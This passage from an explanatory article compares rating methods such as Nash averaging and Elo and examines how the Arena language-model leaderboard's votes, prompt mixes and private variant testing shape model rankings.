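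| Algorithm | Tasks mostly agree with the true ranking | Tasks agree less | Eight clones added | Real Atari scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of scores | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.242 |
| Elo, refitted to all results | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| Nash averaging, recalculated from all results | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.178 | – |
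| Nash averaging, updated round by round | – | – | 0.019 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization looks for ratings whose order disagrees with as few individual comparisons as possible. Maximal lotteries, a voting method from the 1960s, resembles Nash averaging, except that each task counts as a vote for the agent that scored higher.

Nash averaging did worst on the synthetic data. Lanctot and colleagues explain that the player choosing the tasks favors those on which agents score badly, and the rankings on these tasks can be far from the true one. Nash averaging did worst even with clones in the field, despite the proof that clones don't affect it. The version that updates round by round did much better there, possibly because its weights change more smoothly.

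But this was an easy test for a plain average, because the clones were copies of agents, and an agent's average score on a set of tasks doesn't depend on which other agents are present. The error rose slightly, probably because the same number of rounds had to cover 16 agents instead of eight. Duplicating tasks would have been a harder test, since one duplicate reversed the ranking in Balduzzi and colleagues' example.

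The plain average went from best to worst on the Atari scores. These data have no known true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues used as the reference the ranking that disagrees least with those from the 57 individual games. That ranking depends only on the order of the agents in each game, not the size of the gaps between them, which suits Soft Condorcet Optimization particularly well and a plain average badly. Elo did reasonably well in all four columns, and they call it a consistently reliable choice.

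### Small changes that move the ratings

Noise affects equilibrium ratings in another way. Suppose Ann beats Bob in 82% of games, Bob beats Carl in 82%, and Ann and Carl are almost even.

| | Ann | Bob | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 66% | 50% | 34% |
| Nash average if Carl wins 50.5% against Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash average if Ann wins 50.5% against Carl | 0 | −1.5 | −0.02 |

If Carl has a slight edge over Ann, the three form a cycle and tie. If Ann has the edge, she beats both others and takes all the weight. Bob then drops to the rating of someone who wins 18% of his games. Carl is rated almost level with Ann, although Bob beats him easily, because results against Bob no longer count. It takes about 40,000 games between Ann and Carl to tell the two cases apart with reasonable confidence.

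Balduzzi and colleagues point out this kind of jump. They prove the weaker guarantee that a small error in the data makes the equilibrium team at most slightly beatable. The team is therefore safe to use, but the individual ratings can still be badly off. Deviation ratings jump in the same place because, in two-sided games with a single equilibrium, they match Nash averages apart from a constant. α-Rank also jumps if $\alpha$ is large, giving each player a third of the time in the first case and Ann all of it in the second. A smaller $\alpha$ smooths out the jump, but then the ranking depends on the value chosen.

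*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) addresses the problem that researchers rarely have the exact payoff table and have to estimate it from a sample of games. Sampling also gives people a reason to enter clones, and proofs about exact results don't rule out this incentive. According to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a second copy gives an entrant another chance at a lucky score.

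### When a tie is the wrong answer

Equal ratings make sense for rock, paper and scissors, but players of very different skill can also get equal ratings when they form a cycle. If the field consists of KataGo, the attacker that Wang and colleagues trained to beat it, and an amateur who can beat the attacker, Nash averaging rates all three at zero. Those ratings correctly reflect that each player has an opponent that beats it, but they don't help someone who wants a strong Go program to practice against.

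The weights also depend on which entrants are in the field. Adding one new kind of opponent can change both the weights and the ratings, though adding clones of existing entrants leaves the ratings the same. Balduzzi and colleagues write "garbage in, garbage out", and warn that the method can't detect a difference between tasks unless that difference affects the agents in the field. Without the attacker, KataGo would get all the weight and a perfect rating in a field of Go programs and human players.

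Balduzzi and colleagues also admit that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to weight opponents differently. If the user knows the field that an agent will face, the right score is the agent's expected payoff, which is its average payoff weighted by how common each opponent is in that field. When 60% of players choose rock and the rest split evenly, paper earns 0.4 a game and is the best choice, but Nash averaging would still rate the three moves equally. Clones should also count separately in such a field, because if two companies sell the same trading program, other traders meet it twice as often.

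Equilibrium weights are more useful when nobody knows the field, or when opponents will adapt. There is some evidence that they can also describe a real field. In the rock–paper–scissors experiments with people, groups cycled around the Nash equilibrium but were close to it on average. An entrant that stays through many cycles would therefore meet roughly the equilibrium mix, but one that plays only briefly might not. The equilibrium can also differ from one use to another. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that in users' votes on language models, which models get equilibrium weight depends on the language and on whether the task involves code or mathematics.

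Even a known field can change once people act on the ranking. A single player who learns that paper earns 0.4 can switch to it and earn about that much. If everyone switches to paper, scissors becomes the best choice.

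## A leaderboard of language models built from users' votes

AI companies act on rankings too. According to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026), every major lab uses the leaderboard on Arena, a website where members of the public compare language models' answers and vote. Arena says researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created it. It opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and now belongs to a company called Arena Intelligence. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. The company earns about $100 million a year by selling evaluations, some of them to the labs whose models it ranks.

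### From a vote to a score

In the procedure that Arena's *FAQ* describes, a user types a prompt and two models answer it anonymously. The user votes for the better answer and only then sees the models' names. Arena calls each comparison a battle and fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, counting each vote as a win for the preferred model. The fit can also include "style control", extra terms that separate the effect of an answer's appearance from the rest of the score.

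Suppose a share $q_k$ of the prompts is of type $k$, a share $x_j$ of a model's battles is against rival $j$, and model $i$ wins a fraction $w_{ij}(k)$ of its votes against that rival on such prompts. Its overall win rate is

$$s_i = \sum_k q_k \sum_j x_j\, w_{ij}(k).$$

So a model's score depends on the mix of prompts and the mix of rivals. Suppose model A wins 80% of its coding battles against model B but only 30% of its writing battles. If coding makes up 60% of the prompts and writing the rest, A wins 60% overall and leads by about 70 points. If coding makes up 30%, A wins 45% and trails by about 35 points, though neither model has changed.

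LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, ran into this problem early on. Its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) discusses why an older version of GPT-4 was outscoring its replacement. The users or their prompts might have changed since the summer, the comparison might have been unfair because the older version had never faced the models that joined after it left, or people might simply have preferred it. The group put the old version back on the site and collected 1,000 new votes, and the model still did well against the others.

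### Who sets the two mixes

Users write the prompts, but the operators decide which votes count. In July 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a limit on votes from the same prompt. It applies to the most frequent 0.5% of prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. The operators also discard votes on prompts that ask a model to reveal its identity, and votes from users with statistically odd voting patterns.

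They can also change where prompts come from. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May it has counted those votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that these prompts tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding, and that scores might shift slightly. Users in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term to the fit for each bias.

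Companies choose which models to enter and the operators choose the pairings, so both affect which rivals a model faces. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading ones can appear more often. To offset this, the score calculation gives less weight to battles from common pairings. According to the policy, this keeps scores unbiased however the operators set the sampling.

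The scores don't depend on how often each pair of language models is matched only if the Bradley–Terry model fits every pair. Giving every pairing similar weight is a reasonable way to set the mix of opponents, but it isn't the only one, and the mix changes whenever a language model joins or leaves.

### Copying the prompts a model is bad at

In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Siqi Liu, Ian Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how repeated prompts affect ratings. They took 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a set of users' prompts chosen to distinguish between strong models, along with answers from 17 models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than Arena's users, judged every pair of answers to each prompt eight times, four times in each order, for a total of 544,000 judgments.

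The researchers picked prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly and added copies of them to the set. After they had added 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen a long way, although no answer or judgment had changed. For example, a model that wins 60% of its comparisons on the original 500 prompts and 20% on the copies wins 47% overall once there are 250 copies.

Their alternative is a three-player game close to the one Marris and colleagues used for LiveBench, with one player picking prompts that separate the models. The two players who pick models have different roles here, a king and a rebel who tries to beat the king's choice. The king scores between −1 and 1 depending on how clearly the judge prefers the king's answer, and the rebel gets the opposite score. The exception is that a rebel who picks the king's model gets −1. Without that rule, both could settle on the same model, and the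 prompt player would have no difference to find. As with deviation ratings, a model's rating is what the king would gain by switching to it.

This game has many equilibria. Liu and colleagues found 80 in which nobody chooses at random, and more than a hundred others. To pick one, they started with players who choose almost at random and followed the equilibrium as the choices became more precise. Adding copies of an option must not change the starting point. If a player has options A and B and somebody adds four copies of B, choosing evenly among all six puts five sixths of the weight on B and its copies. They therefore designed a version of entropy that treats identical options as one, so that A starts with half the weight and the Bs share the other half. They also calculated ratings from a coarse correlated equilibrium.

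| | Elo | Three-player game, Nash equilibrium | Three-player game, coarse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 500 prompts | the reference order | a few models move one or two places | similar, with three models tied for first |
| Up to 500 copies of prompts that hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini falls well down the ranking | Gemini stays first | Gemini stays first |

Copies that differed slightly from the originals moved the equilibrium rankings only gradually, even when there were 1,000 of them.

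The experiment is good evidence about how the rating rules behave, but not about which model was best, because Gemini judged the contest and won it, and Liu and colleagues warn that models may favor their own answers. The experiment also copied only prompts. Copies of models change Elo ratings too, as in Balduzzi and colleagues' example of three agents, and the three-player game doesn't fully solve that problem. A rebel who picks the king's model gets −1, but a rebel who picks a copy of it under another name gets 0. The copy therefore isn't an exact clone, and the proof doesn't cover it.

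It is also debatable whether ratings should ignore repeated prompts at all. In an election, a thousand people who want the same thing get a thousand votes. Similarly, if a thousand users ask for help with the same kind of spreadsheet, a model that does this well is more useful to them. But if one person sends the same prompt a thousand times, the copies are little evidence of what users need. Arena's limit is a compromise that keeps some copies and drops the rest. Arena matches prompts by a hash, a short code computed from the text, so reworded versions probably get through.

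### Models built to score well

Liu and colleagues simulated how language models might develop under a different rating rule, since the real history can't be rerun. Each simulated model has a level of ability in each of several skills, and each prompt calls for a particular mix of them. A model's margin over a rival on a prompt is the difference in their abilities, weighted by that mix. At every step, a developer tries out random improvements, all of the same total size, and releases a model that takes first place.

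If the prompts call for 40% coding, 30% writing and 30% mathematics on average, a unit of improvement in coding raises a model's score by 0.4, while a unit in writing or mathematics raises it by 0.3. A model therefore climbs the leaderboard fastest by improving at coding every time. In 32 runs, models chosen by Elo became steadily more specialized in whatever skill the starting prompts happened to favor.

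In another version, the simulation also added a prompt at each step, choosing the one out of 64 that best separated the existing models. The models differed most in the skill that developers had been working on, so the new prompts required more of that skill and the specialization grew. When Liu and colleagues used their equilibrium ratings instead, developers moved from one skill to another and the models stayed varied.

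This result does not depend on the rivals. Each model's average margin is its own weighted ability minus the average ability of the field, so changing the rivals shifts all scores equally. In the simulation, the prompt mix rewards some skills more than others and then moves further toward those skills. Whether this happens in practice is less certain. Arena's users write prompts to get answers, not to separate models, although the operators did choose the Arena-Hard prompts to separate models. Real developers also have goals besides a high rating.

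Some developers do aim for the rating, though. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customized for human preference. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made the customization clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They released over 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection and added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard.

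### Private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reviewed 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It reports that an undisclosed policy let a small group of companies test many variants in private and release only the one that scored best. It also reports that a few companies had much more access than others to the site's data and testing.

Picking the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score even if the variants are identical. After 3,000 votes against equally strong rivals, luck typically moves a score by about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical variants would, on average, score about 14 points too high.

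Arena replied that the effect was about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. It said the paper's figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena seems to be right that luck alone adds few points. To gain 100 points from 50 tries, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 45 points, so the variants would really differ and the company would be releasing a version that Arena's users do prefer. That is a legitimate use of testing, but it also gives a company with many tries more chances to fit Arena's particular prompts and voters.

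Arena disputed several other claims:

- It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for.
- The paper put the share of open models at 8.8%. Arena put it at 40.9%, because the paper's figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, which people can download.
- The paper reported a 112% gain from training on Arena data. Arena pointed out that this was on Arena-Hard, with a language model as the judge and no human votes.
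- The paper found that the same model could get different scores. Arena replied that the scores in its example, 1069 and 1054, were within each other's margins of error.

Arena is right about the last claim, but its answer also shows how the advantage arises. A company that enters the same model twice and keeps the higher score gains 15 points by luck, until new votes correct the score.

The operators have changed some of the rules. In their reply, they promised to label a score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Since September 2025 the label has applied to any model that was on the site anonymously before its release, though the policy no longer specifies a number of votes. A company must also confirm in writing that an early-access model is the one it will release, and Arena publishes a list of retired models. Companies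 may still test several variants in private, and Arena still gives them conversations from those tests to help them improve their models.

The leading models' scores are so close that a few points can change their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, by Huang and colleagues (2026), found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change which model came first. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so losing the same number at random would have much less effect. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks next to each model's position, based on the margins of error of all the scores.

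### How far the comparison with evolution goes

On Arena, a model's success changes the mix of opponents that it and other models face. Leading models appear in more battles. The operators may retire a model when several companies offer cheaper ones with better scores, much as low-scoring strategies disappeared from Axelrod's simulated generations. Companies see what wins and build their next models accordingly.

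On Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, which scores them partly by how they behave during tasks, a model's score could drop just because the average of the field changed. Since November 2026, Arena has avoided this by fixing those scores relative to a set of established models, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which reproduces the site's announcements. This keeps the scale steady, but the choice of models still matters for any comparison that a single number can't capture.

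Other parts of the comparison fail. A high score doesn't create copies of the model that earned it. A company can release a model unlike any before it, while the replicator equation describes only changes in the shares of existing strategies. Most importantly, a model answers a prompt without seeing its rival's answer. Tit for tat behaves differently against a defector than against a cooperator, but a model's answer to a question about tax law doesn't depend on which other model is answering.

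A model's standing can still depend on its rivals. Suppose three kinds of prompt are equally common, users always prefer the better answer, and three models rank as follows.

| Prompts | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Mathematics | C | A | B |

A beats B on coding and mathematics, B beats C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and mathematics. Each wins two thirds of its votes against one rival and one third against the other, so all three tie. If another company releases a model just like C, B moves into first place with 56% of its votes, and A falls to 44%. Arena's reweighting can correct for showing C too often, but not for the arrival of a second model like it.

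How much this matters on the real leaderboard depends on how varied the models' strengths are. Liu and colleagues' data offer one hint, because in the coarse correlated equilibrium each of the three top models gained most from comparisons with models from its own company. They speculate that companies choose to release models that do well against their own earlier or smaller ones. If so, a company with many models on the list would be giving its best model easier opponents. But this finding again rests on Gemini's judgments.

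Separate leaderboards reduce the dependence on both mixes. In November 2025 the site added rankings for eight occupational fields and one for the hardest 5.5% of prompts. A law firm can look up the legal ranking, whose prompts are closer to its own.

### Cycles among models and contradictions by judges

In the example with A, B and C, every user judges consistently and the cycle comes from the models' different strengths. A cycle can also come from an inconsistent judge. If a judge prefers A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's on the same prompt, those preferences don't show whether the models' strengths form a cycle.

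Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured how often language models make circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families ranked households in need of housing services and patients in emergency rooms, comparing two cases at a time. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of circular trios divided by the largest number possible. With five cases, at most five of the ten trios can be circular, so a single one gives 0.8. A judge that flips coins scores close to 0 when there are many cases.

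They also measured how well a judge's rankings agreed from one run to the next. Llama's rankings had the fewest contradictions within a run, while Qwen's were the most stable between runs. A judge that gave a new arbitrary order in each run would have no contradictions within a run, but its rankings would be useless. Another judge could repeat the same contradiction in every run, so a cycle that reappears when the same judge repeats the test may still come from the judge.

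Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, propose removing contradictory verdicts before ranking the models. They have a language model reword each prompt several ways, and a judge compares every pair of models on each wording. They discard the wordings whose verdicts contain too many cycles, then fit Bradley–Terry or a similar statistical model to the remaining verdicts.

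This wouldn't hide a real cycle like the one between A, B and C, because there the verdicts on each prompt are consistent and the cycle appears only in the totals. But Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that judges contradict themselves more when the answers are close in quality. Discarding those prompts therefore raises the share of prompts that clearly separate models. The same kind of selection increased specialization in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

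Arena's voters normally see only two answers to a prompt, so one person's votes on that prompt can't form a cycle. A cycle in the combined votes could reflect real differences in the models' strengths, but it could also arise by chance among nearly equal models, or because different pairs were compared on different prompts. To tell these apart, researchers would need many people to vote on every pair of models using the same prompts. Arena-Hard has a fixed set of prompts, but in the studies that used it, a language model judged the answers.
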